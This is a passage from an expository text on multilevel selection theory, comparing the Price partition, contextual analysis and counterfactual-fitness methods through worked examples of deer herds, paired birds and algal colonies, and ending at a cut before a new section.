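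Fast deer still leave two more offspring than slow deer in the same herd, so β1 is 2. The between-group slope is now 4, because W increases by 2 when Z increases by 0.5. β2 is therefore 4 − 2 = 2, the same as when the wolves chose herds by their speed. But if we gave a deer faster companions and left it on the same grass, its fitness would not change. Deer in fast herds do better than their own speed would predict, and β2 correctly measures this difference, but the herd's speed does not cause it.

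More generally, let U be an unmeasured condition that all members of a group share, and suppose that each unit of it adds c offspring. If fitness otherwise depends only on the individual's own trait, the condition leaves the within-group slope unchanged and

β2 = c · Cov(U, Z) / Var(Z)

β2 is then zero only if the condition has no effect or is uncorrelated with the group trait. In a study of three herds, some correlation is almost inevitable. Studying more herds makes an accidental correlation less likely, but it doesn't help if fast deer regularly take over the best pastures.

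The unmeasured cause may even be a trait of the individuals themselves. Suppose the extra offspring come from an inherited resistance to a parasite, which protects only the deer that has it. If each herd is a family whose members are equally resistant, and the fast families happen to be the resistant ones, the numbers are the same as before. Here β2 gives a false positive in the strict sense, because nothing about the herd affects any deer. Goodnight mentions several things besides kinship that make group members alike, including shared diseases and symbionts, culture, and changes that the group makes to its surroundings. Some of these really are effects of the group, so a biologist who finds a nonzero β2 needs to know which of them produced it.

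An unmeasured cause can also hide a group effect. Suppose each deer benefits from both its own speed and its herd's, with fitness 1 + 2z + 2Z before the effect of grass, but the slowest herd now has the best grass and the fastest herd the worst. The grass cancels the benefit of herd speed, so the herds' average fitnesses are 3, 3.5 and 4, the between-group slope is 2, and β2 is zero. A group effect therefore guarantees a nonzero β2 only if we have not left out a cause that cancels it.

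Goodnight describes a field study of the wildflower *Impatiens capensis* that shows how this affects the interpretation of real data. The plants grew in a continuous population, so Lori Stevens and colleagues defined each plant's group as the plants within 0.25 metres, because those farther away had little influence on its fitness. Larger plants produced more open flowers, and the size of their neighbours made no detectable difference. For the closed flowers, which pollinate themselves, being large helped a plant, but having large neighbours harmed it by about as much. Plants this close together probably share soil and light, and good soil would tend to produce both large neighbours and high fitness, which would push β2 upwards. Good soil therefore cannot easily explain the harm from large neighbours, but it could have hidden a similar harm in the case of open flowers.

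If we can measure the shared cause, and it varies separately from the group trait, we can add it to the regression as another predictor. Among the three herds, the quality of the grass rises exactly in step with Z, so no regression could separate their effects. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that we can interpret the terms of the Price equation causally only if we make substantive assumptions about the causal structure behind them. The same is true of β2. An experiment can test such an assumption. Suppose we moved the slowest herd to the best pasture and the fastest herd to the worst. If the grass is responsible for the extra offspring, both herds will average 2.5 offspring per deer in the next season. If the herd's speed is responsible, the slowest herd will still average 1.5 and the fastest 3.5.

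## When individual fitness is not linear in the trait

Contextual analysis works for the deer because each extra unit of speed adds the same number of offspring. For many traits, the effect of an extra unit varies. A deer that can already outrun every wolf gains nothing from being faster, and a bird with a medium-sized beak may do worse than birds with small or large ones. When fitness depends only on an individual's own trait but the relationship isn't linear, a regression that assumes a straight line can indicate a group effect that doesn't exist.

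### Groups with the same average but different fitness

We now write own-trait fitness as w = f(z), where f can be any curve. We can then no longer work out a group's fitness from its average trait alone. Suppose that w = 1 + z². Averaging over the members of a group makes W equal to 1 plus the average of z². The variance of z inside the group, V, is the average of z² minus Z², so

W = 1 + Z² + V

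A group whose two members both have a trait of 1 has an average of 1 and no variance, so its fitness is 2. A group whose members have traits of 0 and 2 also has an average of 1, but its variance is 1 and its fitness is 3. Its members leave 1 and 5 offspring, while each member of the uniform group leaves 2. The mixed group has higher fitness because raising the trait from 1 to 2 adds three offspring, while lowering it from 1 to 0 removes only one.

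For any smooth curve, provided the members of a group don't differ too much,

W ≈ f(Z) + ½·f″(Z)·V

where f″ is the second derivative of f, which is positive if the curve bends upwards and negative if it bends downwards. It is zero for a straight line, which is why the spread of speeds within a herd had no effect on the herd's fitness.

Gravelle (1998), in *How much of the relation between population mortality and unequal distribution*, applied the same algebra to a well-known finding in public health. Several studies had found higher mortality in populations with less equal incomes, even after allowing for average income. Some researchers concluded that living in an unequal society is bad for a person's health, whatever that person earns. Gravelle showed that the association could arise even if each person's risk of death depended only on their own income. Extra income reduces that risk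 less for the rich than for the poor. If two countries have the same average income, the poor in the less equal country have less income than the poor in the other, and the rich have more by the same amount. The lower incomes cause more deaths among the poor than the higher incomes prevent among the rich, so the less equal country has higher mortality.

The same problem affects attempts to find out how inequality might cause harm. For example, if people's spending on alcohol rises more than proportionally with income, a wider spread of incomes raises average consumption even if stress plays no part. Higher drinking in unequal societies is therefore not enough to show that inequality acts through stress. Gravelle did not deny that inequality might also affect individuals, but argued that we cannot learn from studies of whole populations how much of the association is due to such an effect,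 and that we need data on individuals.

Biologists who use contextual analysis do have data on individuals. This protects them only if they also get the shape of the curve right.

### Three pairs of birds

In an invented population of six birds, z is beak size, measured so that a medium beak is 0. Birds with large beaks eat hard seeds well, birds with small beaks eat soft seeds well, and birds with medium beaks eat both badly. Each bird leaves 1 + z² offspring. The birds live in pairs, but food is plentiful and no bird affects how many offspring its companion leaves.

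| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak sizes z | 1 and 1 | 0 and −1 | 0 and −1 |
| Offspring w | 2 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Group trait Z | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Group fitness W | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance of z inside the pair | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Covariance of w and z inside the pair | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The average beak size is 0 among the parents and also among the ten offspring, of which four have large beaks, four have small beaks and two have medium beaks. The total covariance between beak size and fitness is therefore zero.

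Neither term of the Price partition is zero, however. Since the average of Z is 0, the between-group term is the average of W·Z, which is (2 − 0.75 − 0.75)/3 = 1/6. The within-group term is (0 − 0.25 − 0.25)/3 = −1/6. Birds with larger beaks do worse than their companions, but pairs with larger beaks do better than other pairs. We expect this pattern from altruism, so someone who saw only these two numbers might think a large beak was a sacrifice for the good of the pair.

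Contextual analysis makes matters worse. The variance of Z is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 1/2, and the average variance within pairs is (0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3 = 1/6, so Var(z) is 2/3. The within-group slope is −1/6 divided by 1/6, which gives β1 = −1. The between-group slope is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3, so β2 = 1/3 − (−1) = 4/3. The contextual partition is then

β1·Var(z) + β2·Var(Z) = −2/3 + 2/3 = 0

Although no bird affects another, the method that removed the by-product in the deer example has quadrupled it here, raising the group term from 1/6 to 2/3.

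The neighbour approach doesn't solve the problem either. Its coefficients are −1 + (4/3)/2 = −1/3 for a bird's own beak size and (4/3)/2 = 2/3 for its companion's. Interpreted as a cost and a benefit, they mean that each unit of beak size leaves a bird with a third of an offspring fewer and its companion with two thirds of an offspring more. The correlation between companions is 1/2, and half the benefit equals the cost, so the birds look like altruists in Hamilton's model at the point where altruism neither spreads nor declines.

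If we put the two small-beaked birds together and pair each large-beaked bird with a medium one, every sign reverses. The between-group term becomes −1/6, the within-group term becomes 1/6, and β2 becomes −4/3. If we instead pair each large-beaked bird with a small-beaked one and put the two medium birds together, both Price terms are zero. Each bird's number of offspring is the same in all three arrangements.

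### Two slopes from one curve

β2 is the between-group slope minus the within-group slope. When fitness rises in a straight line with an individual's own trait, its slope is the same everywhere, so any difference between the two must come from something else, such as a group effect. But a curve has different slopes in different places. Among the birds, the only pairs with any variation inside them contain a small beak and a medium one, so the within-group slope comes entirely from the part of the curve where fitness falls. The between-group slope also depends on the large-beaked pair, at the other end.

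We can work out the size of the error for any quadratic curve, w = a + bz + cz². To keep the algebra short, we measure z from the population average, so that the average of Z is zero. Inside one group, each member's trait is Z + d, where d is its deviation from the group average, and its square is Z² + 2Zd + d². The first term is the same for every member and doesn't affect the covariance. The second has a covariance of 2ZV with the trait. The third has none if the traits are spread symmetrically around the group average, as they always are in a group of two. The covariance of w and z inside the group is therefore bV + 2cZV. Averaging over groups and dividing by the average variance within them, E(V), gives

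within-group slope = b + 2c·Cov(V, Z) / E(V)

Group fitness is a + bZ + c(Z² + V), so

between-group slope = b + c·[E(Z³) + Cov(V, Z)] / Var(Z)

When we subtract the first slope from the second, b cancels out and leaves

β2 = c · { [E(Z³) + Cov(V, Z)] / Var(Z) − 2·Cov(V, Z) / E(V) }

For the birds, c is 1, E(Z³) is 1/4 and Cov(V, Z) is −1/12. The first fraction is 1/3 and the second is −1, so β2 is 4/3, as before. Most of the error comes from the second fraction, which is negative because the pairs with smaller beaks are also more varied.

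A curved relationship between trait and fitness does not always make β2 nonzero. If the group averages are spread symmetrically and the varied groups have neither higher nor lower averages than the uniform ones, E(Z³) and Cov(V, Z) are both zero, and so is β2. In a large population, β2 is also close to zero if individuals join groups at random, whatever the shape of the curve. The best straight line for predicting fitness from the individual's own trait leaves errors because the true relationship is curved. Least squares makes these errors uncorrelated with the individual's own trait, and random grouping makes them uncorrelated with its companions' traits. They are therefore uncorrelated with the group average, so adding that average to the regression doesn't improve the fit.

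The danger arises when similar individuals group together. Such grouping also enlarged the by-product in the deer example. In the bird example, the two large-beaked birds live together, and the small-beaked birds live with medium-beaked ones.

The problem also requires a trait with at least three values. If the trait has only two, a straight line always passes through both fitnesses, so fitness that depends only on an individual's own trait is automatically linear and β2 is zero. Many theoretical models therefore avoid the problem, including those with only altruists and non-altruists. *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* uses a model with two alleles. It also assumes that individual and group traits have additive effects on fitness, which it calls a gross simplification made to compare causal structures. But biologists who measure height, speed or aggression in the field usually find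 many values.

For example, *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations* uses contextual analysis to relate each male's fitness to his own mating aggression and to the average aggression in his local pool. If more aggression brings diminishing gains in mating, a straight line fitted to a male's own aggression misses part of its effect on his fitness, and the pool's average may account for some of what the line misses. This would be less likely if aggressive males were distributed randomly among the pools.

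### An observation that would decide

The contextual equation for the six birds, including its constant, is

w = 5/3 − z + (4/3)·Z

It predicts the fitness of every bird exactly, and so does w = 1 + z². The equations differ only for combinations that do not occur in the population.

| | Own-trait fitness | Contextual equation |
|---|---|---|
| Large beak, group average 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Medium beak, group average −0.5 | 1 | 1 |
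| Small beak, group average −0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Large beak, group average 0.5 | 2 | 4/3 |
| Medium beak, group average 0.5 | 1 | 7/3 |

We can't choose between the quadratic and the contextual equation on simplicity, because each has three coefficients. With only three kinds of bird to fit, both fit perfectly, so the fit isn't evidence for either. Lehtonen notes that we can calculate the coefficients of a general regression model from any relevant dataset after the fact, which makes the model true almost by definition. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies of group and multilevel selection, Martins and Nomura (2026) likewise warn that we can't infer from the algebra of a partition which process produced the associations.

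We could decide between the two accounts by pairing a large-beaked bird from the first pair with a medium-beaked one. The average of the new pair is 0.5. If fitness depends only on a bird's own beak, the large-beaked bird will still leave two offspring. If the contextual equation describes a real group effect, it will leave 4/3 on average, because it has lost a helpful companion. The predictions differ more for the medium-beaked bird, which should leave one offspring on the first account and 7/3 on the second, since its new companion has a much larger beak than its old one. Numbers of offspring also vary by chance, so we would need many such pairs, but detecting a difference of more than one offspring per medium-beaked bird would not take an especially large sample.

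### Adding a curve to the regression

If an experiment is impossible, we can add z² to the regression, so that fitness may follow a curve in the individual's own trait:

w = a + β1·z + γ·z² + β2·Z + error

Biologists already use squared terms to study selection that favours extreme or intermediate traits. But a regression on z, z² and Z doesn't work for the six birds, because all of them satisfy z² = 2/3 − z + (4/3)·Z. Since z and Z determine z², the regression can't separate the effect of the curve from that of the group, and adding more pairs of the same two kinds wouldn't help.

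Adding one pair of a new kind removes the false group effect, but only if the regression includes z². Suppose that a fourth pair, with one large and one medium beak, forms naturally, and that the large-beaked bird leaves two offspring and the medium-beaked bird one, as own-trait fitness predicts. The regression with z² then gives γ = 1 and β2 = 0, which is correct. Without z², the same eight birds give β1 = −1/3 and β2 = 16/27, or about 0.59, so the false group effect is smaller than before but hasn't disappeared.

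Another method is to calculate the outcome expected in each group if groups had no effect. *Relation between income inequality and mortality* (1999) tests Gravelle's argument this way on the fifty American states and Washington, DC. From the observed risk of death at each level of income and the distribution of incomes in each state, it calculates the mortality each state would have if the association with inequality were entirely an artefact. A biologist could similarly estimate the curve f from individuals, use it to predict each group's fitness, and check whether the groups' actual fitness differs from the predictions.

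This method can miss a real group effect. If the contextual equation were true, the average fitness of large-, medium- and small-beaked birds in these pairs would still be 2, 1 and 2, so we would estimate the curve as 1 + z² and predict every pair's fitness perfectly. To avoid this, we need to estimate the curve from individuals whose groups do not vary systematically with their own trait, or compare individuals that have the same trait but live in different groups.

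A squared term may also have the wrong shape. If a deer escapes whenever it runs faster than the wolves and otherwise dies, its chance of survival jumps at one speed, and a quadratic fits that jump poorly. The average speed of the herd may then account for some of what the quadratic misses. When the trait has only a few values, we can avoid this by giving each value its own coefficient, which assumes nothing about the curve. With a continuous trait, we need a flexible curve and many individuals, and similar individuals must live in different kinds of group. Otherwise the estimates will be so uncertain that we may fail to detect a real group effect.

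The group effect may also be curved, or differ between individuals. For example, fast companions might help a slow deer more than a fast one. A regression that allows a curved effect of the individual's own trait but gives the group average the same effect on everyone would still describe such a population badly.

Inaccurate measurements of the trait can create an apparent group effect even when we fit the correct curve. *Hierarchical Linear Models* warns that a school's average social status may seem to affect its pupils only because the average carries part of the effect of a badly measured individual status. Random errors in measuring speed make the within-group slope too shallow, but they largely cancel out in the average of a large herd. Suppose that each unit of true speed adds two offspring and that the errors have the same variance as true speed within herds. The within-group slope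 falls to 1 while the between-group slope stays close to 2, so β2 is about 1 even though the herd has no effect.

β2 also depends on the scale we choose for the trait. If we had recorded how far each beak was from medium size, in either direction, each bird would have had one offspring plus one for each unit of the new trait, so fitness would have been linear in that trait and β2 would have been zero. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, a 2025 study of marmots, warns that contextual analysis is sensitive to how biologists standardise traits, and recommends basing the choice on the processes that produce selection. The study compares individuals' social behaviour within each group and year, but compares group traits across all groups and all 19 years. For the birds, the relevant process is feeding, and knowing how they feed would lead us to expect a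 curve before we fitted any regression.

### Additive fitness and the level of selection

In the 1980s, the philosophers William Wimsatt and Elisabeth Lloyd proposed using additivity to identify the level at which selection acts. According to Okasha, their basic argument was that if all the variance in fitness at some level is additive, there is no selection at that level, and all the selection must be at lower levels. The idea is attractive because if we can explain the success of a herd of deer by adding up the contributions of its members, we don't seem to need selection at the level of the herd to explain it.

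Sober and Wilson objected in 1994 that altruism can be additive. In the two groups of five, replacing a non-altruist with an altruist adds seven offspring to the group's total, however many altruists it already has, so group fitness is linear, 2 + 7Z. But altruists change the fitness of their companions, and group selection appears in both the Price partition and contextual analysis. Additive variance in group fitness therefore does not rule out group selection.

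Okasha separates this claim from its converse, that without group selection, groups can differ in fitness only additively. He argues that this half of the additivity criterion is false on the Price reading but true on the contextual one. On the contextual reading, the absence of group selection means that individuals of the same type have the same fitness in every group. Suppose there are two types, A and S. Replacing an S with an A then always changes the group's total output by the difference between their fitnesses, so group fitness changes linearly with the proportion of A.

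The birds seem to contradict this, since own-trait fitness gave groups with the same average trait different fitnesses. But "additive" can mean two things here. Okasha means that the proportions of the different types in a group fully explain its fitness. That remains true with three types or more. If p₀, p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of a group's members with traits of 0, 1 and 2, and fitness is 1 + z², then

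W = p₀ + 2p₁ + 5p₂

This gives 2 for the group with traits of 1 and 1, and 3 for the group with 0 and 2. Group fitness is linear in the group's composition but not in its average trait. With only two types, the average trait determines the composition, so group fitness is linear in both. With three or more, groups with the same average trait can differ in composition, so a regression on the average trait discards information we need.

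The surviving half of the criterion also depends on what we mean by no group selection. It holds if we mean that groups have no effect on their members' fitness, as Okasha does, but not if we mean only that β2 is zero. Suppose that birds live in pairs and come in two types, with z = 0 and z = 1, and that a pair benefits from containing one of each, perhaps because they notice different predators. Both members of a mixed pair leave two offspring, and every other bird leaves one. If there is one pair of each possible kind, the group averages are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the group fitnesses are 1, 2 and 1. The between-group and within-group slopes are both zero, so β2 and the Price between-group term are zero too. But a bird's fitness depends on its companion, and group fitness isn't linear in the proportion of either type. To detect this effect, we would have to add Z² to the regression.

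Bourrat distinguishes two further ideas that both sound like additivity, and proposes a test for each. In the first test, we replace one member of a group with another. If the group's character always changes in proportion to the difference between the two members' traits, Bourrat calls the group's character contextually additive. In the second test, we take a member out of the group. If its trait stays the same when it lives alone, the group's character is aggregative, meaning that it is just the sum of what its members would do on their own.

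The birds and the altruists give opposite results when we apply these tests to fitness. Replacing a bird that has a trait of 0 with one that has a trait of 1 adds one offspring to the group, but replacing a 1 with a 2 adds three, so the birds fail the substitution test. They pass the removal test, because a bird living alone leaves as many offspring as it did in its pair. The altruists pass the substitution test, since each replacement adds seven offspring, but fail the removal test, because an individual loses the help of its group when it is removed. The removal test is more relevant to whether a group affects its members. But Bourrat points out that taking a group apart can destroy its members, and that where an individual's trait varies with its surroundings, we would have to measure the trait across the normal range of conditions outside the group.

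## Ruling out groups that have no effect on their members

We can leave the regression unchanged and be stricter about which sets of individuals we treat as groups. Clarke (2016), in *A levels-of-selection approach to evolutionary individuality*, illustrates the need with a population of tall and short giraffes that mix freely. Tall giraffes are fitter because they can reach more leaves. If a biologist treats the tall giraffes as one group and the short ones as another, height doesn't vary within either group, so the Price partition assigns all the selection to the between-group term. Clarke wanted to use the between-group share of selection to measure how far a group has become an individual in its own right, as the cells of an animal's body have. By that measure, each of these two groups would count as a complete individual, with the giraffes as its parts.

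Shelton and Michod use "pseudo-group", a term they take from Peter Godfrey-Smith and Benjamin Kerr, for a set of individuals that we count as a group although membership does not affect their fitness. When wolves chase deer one at a time, for example, the herds are pseudo-groups even though they physically exist. Checking that groups physically exist is therefore not enough to rule out pseudo-groups.

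### Groups defined by interaction

In their 1998 book *Unto Others*, Sober and Wilson use the Price partition but apply it only to trait groups, a concept Wilson introduced in 1975. An individual's trait group consists of the others whose trait affects its fitness. Okasha explains that we must therefore identify the groups separately for each trait, and that an animal may belong to one group for body size and another for parental care. In Clarke's examples, the group for warning calls is everyone within earshot, and the group for feeding is everyone who competes for the same food.

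Under own-trait fitness, an individual's fitness depends only on its own trait, so there are no trait groups. This removes the between-group term, and with it the false positive, even when fitness is not linear in the trait. In the previous section's example of six birds, every regression on a pair's average beak size gave a false positive, but no bird affected its companion, so the pairs were not trait groups.

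The difficulty is that a biologist must already know whether a group affects its members. The birds' numbers looked like those of altruists, and someone who believed in the altruism would have accepted the pairs as trait groups. Contextual analysis, which Okasha suggests we can think of as a way of detecting trait groups, would have detected them among the birds even though there were none.

### The whole by-product returns with a tiny interaction

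Suppose that a deer's fitness depends on its own speed and also, to some extent, on the average speed of its herd:

w = bz + cZ

This is the contextual regression without its constant and error, with b and c as β1 and β2, so the between-group term is

Cov(W, Z) = (b + c)·Var(Z)

As c approaches zero, this approaches b·Var(Z), which is the entire by-product. But when c is exactly zero, the herds are no longer trait groups and there is no group selection. The table shows this jump for the herds with none, two and four fast deer, with b = 2 and Var(Z) = 1/6.

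| Effect of herd speed, c | Between-group term, if the herds are trait groups | Group term in contextual analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.367 | 0.033 |
| 0.002 | 0.334 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | no trait groups | 0 |
| −0.002 | 0.333 | −0.0003 |

When c is 0.002, raising a herd's average speed from 0 to 1 adds only one fawn for every 500 deer, apart from what the deer gain from their own speed. Yet this effect is enough to raise the share of selection that we attribute to groups from nothing to two thirds. In the last row, fast companions harm a deer very slightly and the herd has no other effect on it, but we would still report strong group selection in favour of speed.

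Requiring some minimum amount of interaction would only move the jump to that minimum, and any particular minimum would be hard to justify. Clarke asks how much interaction is enough, given that everything in the universe arguably interacts with everything else. Deer in the same herd eat the same grass and catch the same diseases, so we could rarely be confident that c is exactly zero.

Sober and Wilson could fairly defend their definition by replying that whether a group exists is a yes-or-no question, so the answer has to change suddenly somewhere. But the between-group term is supposed to be an amount of selection, and it changes by a third of an offspring when almost nothing has changed for the deer. Shelton and Michod point out that if we expect group selection to increase gradually with the group effect, we are already using "group selection" to mean effects of the group on individuals,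 as contextual analysis does, and not differences in fitness between groups.

Okasha thinks anyone who accepts trait groups should make that change of meaning. Trait groups are defined by interaction because interactions matter to evolution. If they do matter, we should measure their effect, but the Price partition uses them only to decide which groups to admit and then measures something else. If differences in group fitness were all that mattered, there would be no reason to prefer trait groups to geographical ones. Sober and Wilson may not object strongly. According to Okasha, a footnote in *Unto Others* calls the contextual approach superior, although it adds that the difference is unimportant for the book's purposes. Trait groups seem to be a good way to decide which individuals belong together, but a poor basis for measuring the strength of group selection.

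### Overlapping neighbours and enforced groups

Some interactions do not divide a population into separate groups. Clarke imagines that a short giraffe is safer from predators while it stands near a tall one, and that the giraffes change neighbours from day to day. Each giraffe then has its own trait group, made up of itself and its neighbours, and these groups overlap. The Price partition requires every individual to be in exactly one group, because otherwise the two terms may not add up to the total covariance.

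Clarke keeps the Price partition but counts the between-group term as group selection only when an "individuating mechanism" maintains it. These mechanisms limit heritable differences in fitness among the members of a group. For example, worker bees eat eggs that other workers lay, so a worker gains little by laying her own. Animals set aside a line of germ cells, so a skin cell that divides unusually fast leaves no descendants in the next generation. Selection between giraffe herds would count as group selection if a hormone kept tall and short giraffes together and predators responded to the average height of the herd.

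This excludes the two lists of giraffes, but not every pseudo-group. Clarke also treats development from a single cell as an individuating mechanism, because it makes the members of a group genetically alike. Suppose algal cells stay together after dividing, so that each colony descends from one cell, but living in a colony neither helps nor harms them. The mechanism is present, so all the variation is between colonies. Yet each cell would do just as well alone, so the between-group term is still a by-product. Clarke might accept this result, since the aim was to identify objects that selection can act on as wholes. But the presence of the mechanism does not show whether the colony affects its cells.

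### Colonies of identical cells

We can't answer that question with contextual analysis if the members of each colony are identical, because we can then estimate only the sum of β1 and β2, as with Sober's groups of uniform height. Observing more colonies of the same kind would not help.

Shelton and Michod faced this problem with the volvocine algae, a group of green algae that includes single-celled *Chlamydomonas* and many-celled *Volvox*. A cell of a single-celled species may grow to about eight times its original size and then rapidly divide three times, producing eight daughters. If the daughters stay together for a while instead of swimming off, they form a colony descended from one cell. *Basichlamys*, one of the earliest colonial forms to branch off, has only a few cells per colony. Mutations have little opportunity to arise in so few divisions, and Shelton and Michod consider it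 reasonable to treat the cells as identical.

Shelton and Michod's model in *Group Selection and Group Adaptation During a Major Evolutionary Transition* (2014) follows one trait, the share of a cell's resources that goes into growth. A higher share makes the cell grow faster but also makes it more likely to die, so a cell living alone does best with an intermediate share. Shelton and Michod first let daughter cells stay together without any effect on their fitness. These colonies are pseudo-groups, and the same share is still best. When large colonies instead protect their members, so that mortality falls as the number of cells rises, a different share is best. Shelton and Michod can make this protection arbitrarily weak, which brings the colonies arbitrarily close to pseudo-groups. The Price partition assigns all the selection to the between-group term in every case.

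### Comparing a cell with itself alone

To measure how close a colony is to a pseudo-group, Shelton and Michod use counterfactual fitness, Ω. This is the fitness that a cell with the same traits would have in a population of single cells. We can write w as Ω + (w − Ω), which divides the covariance into two parts:

Cov(w, z) = Cov(w − Ω, z) + Cov(Ω, z)

Cov(Ω, z) is the selection that would occur if the cells lived alone. Cov(w − Ω, z) is the additional selection that depends on living in colonies. In a pseudo-group, w equals Ω for every cell, so Cov(w − Ω, z) is zero.

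In an invented example, three colonies contain the same number of cells, and all the cells within each colony have the same allocation to growth.

| | Colony 1 | Colony 2 | Colony 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation to growth z | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Offspring of a cell living alone, Ω | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Offspring added by colony life, w − Ω | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Offspring of a cell in the colony, w | 3 | 7 | 8 |

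An allocation of 3 is the best in a colony but the worst alone. The Price between-group term is 5/3, which is the sum of the colonies' contribution, Cov(w − Ω, z) = 2, and the by-product, Cov(Ω, z) = −1/3. The by-product therefore offsets part of the colonies' effect. If protection were a hundred times weaker, the colonies' contribution would fall to 0.02, but all the selection would still count as between-colony selection in the Price partition.

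The solitary cells provide the information that contextual analysis lacked. In the colonies, group fitness rises by 2.5 for each unit of Z, and any β1 and β2 that sum to 2.5 fit the data equally well. Among the solitary cells, the slope is −0.5. If we take this as the effect of a cell's own trait, the effect of the colony must be 3. The comparison also works for the six birds, without guessing the shape of a curve. Each bird leaves 1 + z² offspring whether it lives alone or in a pair, so w − Ω is zero.

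Shelton and Michod describe Cov(Ω, z), divided by average fitness, as the change that would have happened in pseudo-groups. When colony life changes average fitness, this is exact only if we divide by the average fitness of solitary cells. In the example, that average is 3, and the cells' average allocation would fall by 0.11 if they lived alone. Dividing by the colonial average of 6 gives a fall of only 0.06. The 2014 version of the model uses relative fitness, which avoids the problem if we divide w and Ω each by its own average. If the only effect of colony life were to double every cell's output, the average trait would change just as it would among solitary cells, but the formula above would attribute half the selection to colonies. With relative fitness, the colonies' contribution would be zero.

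### Two kinds of individual selection

Shelton and Michod call Cov(w − Ω, z) group-specific selection and Cov(Ω, z) global individual selection. They distinguish both from within-group selection, the competition between members of the same group. Biologists use "individual selection" for either global individual selection or within-group selection, but the algae show that the two are different. Identical cells can't differ in fitness within a colony, so there is no within-group selection, but a cell's own growth and mortality still influence which colonies do well.

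Shelton and Michod expect that all three kinds of selection can occur together, but we can't learn how to combine them from a model in which group members are identical. In mixed groups, adding them up would count some selection twice. When wolves chase individual deer in the herds with none, two and four fast members, global individual selection is the full 0.5, and 0.167 of that takes place within herds. To avoid this, we could divide both Cov(w − Ω, z) and Cov(Ω, z) into between-group and within-group parts, but that would give four terms instead of three.

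Shelton and Michod also discuss earlier models in which some cells replicate faster than others in the same colony. They doubt that global and within-group selection can oppose each other, because such cells would also do better alone. They may be right about those models, but the two kinds of selection can oppose each other for other traits. Suppose that a cell makes a toxin that kills its neighbours and frees food for itself. Toxin producers do better than the other cells in a mixed colony, but alone they use resources to make the toxin and gain nothing from it.

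The toxin also conflicts with the method's main assumption, that only group selection can make cells worse off when they leave the group. The assumption is reasonable for colonies of identical cells, where within-group selection can't occur. In a mixed colony, within-group selection can spread the toxin and so reduce the fitness that cells would have alone. If we called this group selection because the toxin's advantage depends on having neighbours, we would have to count a cell that poisons its own colony as an example of group selection.

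In a later chapter, *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, Michod limits the assumption to models without genetic drift, pleiotropy (one gene affecting several traits) or epistasis (the effect of one gene depending on others), and says the problem needs more work. Drift is a particular concern when groups have existed for a long time. Cells that always live in colonies may lose an ability they would need only when living alone, simply because selection no longer removes the mutations that damage it.

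### When solitary fitness is unknown or undefined

The method also requires us to decide what an individual would do alone. In the two groups of five altruists and non-altruists, each altruist gave up one offspring to help its companions. Suppose a solitary altruist would still give up that offspring, like a monkey that gives alarm calls when no others can hear. Then Ω is 1 for altruists and 2 for the others, global individual selection is −0.25, and group-specific selection is 0.40. If a solitary altruist would keep that offspring, like a monkey that calls only in company, Ω is 2 for everyone. Global individual selection is then 0 and group-specific selection is 0.15, even though what happens in the groups is the same.

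We also have to decide where the solitary individual would live. For the three herds on different pastures, w − Ω is zero if each deer stays on its own pasture when we separate it from the herd. If we test every deer on the same pasture instead, the difference in grass becomes part of w − Ω and appears as group-specific selection of 0.083. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, similarly warn about comparing fitness across environments. If one of two identical plants produces more seeds because it receives more resources, it is not fitter in the sense that matters for natural selection.

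Biologists reportedly have not agreed on how to measure counterfactual fitness. One possibility is to shake the culture so that cells can't form groups, though shaking may affect them in other ways. Another is to engineer mutants that don't stick together, but the mutation may have side effects. Nobody has yet established how well either method works.

An experiment can measure how both grouped and single cells perform without showing exactly how the grouped cells would do alone. In *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity*, 49 of 97 algal clones from populations that had lived with predators formed groups, compared with 15 of 112 from populations without predators. The groups survived predators better than single cells but grew more slowly. This is good evidence that grouping has both a benefit and a drawback. But clones that form groups may also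 differ from single-celled clones in other traits, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of grouping.

Sometimes the groups are too unstable to measure. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* studies cells that grow for 24 hours and then have to sink quickly to survive, which they do by clumping. The clumps form and fuse so fast that the researchers could not measure their composition and fitness, which the Price partition requires. Instead, they studied growth separately from survival during settling. This is a practical alternative when a life cycle has distinct phases and the groups matter mainly in one of them.

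When solitary life is possible but always fatal, Ω is zero for every cell, and all the selection is group-specific. That seems right for cells that have come to depend wholly on a body, and Shelton and Michod use the decline of Ω to track the evolution of multicellular organisms. But we can't use the method to separate selection on genes from selection on the deer that carry them, because a copy of a gene outside any organism has no fitness at all, rather than a fitness of zero.

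Even a perfect measurement of Ω would not necessarily identify what causes selection in the group. Bourrat and colleagues give the example of yeast that grows in branching clusters called snowflakes. A single yeast cell does best if it is round, but elongated cells pack better into a snowflake, so selection there favours elongation. If elongated cells also did better alone, the snowflakes would evolve in the same way, because their cells are not living alone. They conclude that counterfactual fitness, which here means how well a cell would do alone, has no direct causal role in this evolution, although they find it useful for detecting trade-offs and for guessing what the single-celled ancestor was like.

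To extend their example, suppose that elongation gave a solitary cell, for some unrelated reason, exactly the advantage that better packing gives a cell in a snowflake. Cov(w − Ω, z) would then be zero, and the snowflakes would look like pseudo-groups. But the cells in them would get their advantage from packing, which requires a group.

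## Whether the between-group term overcounts group selection

Whether the between-group term is too large depends on what we want it to measure. Heisler and Damuth think it overcounts group selection, and Okasha agrees on balance, because all three require the group to affect its members' fitness. Price and Hamilton required only that groups with different traits contribute unequally to the next generation, which is what the term measures. Thies and Watson, in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution*, argue that neither definition suits every population, because the right measure depends on how fitness arises. In Frank's view, the Price equation is an identity, so any error must come from the causal interpretation someone adds to it.

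### Unequal output as a definition

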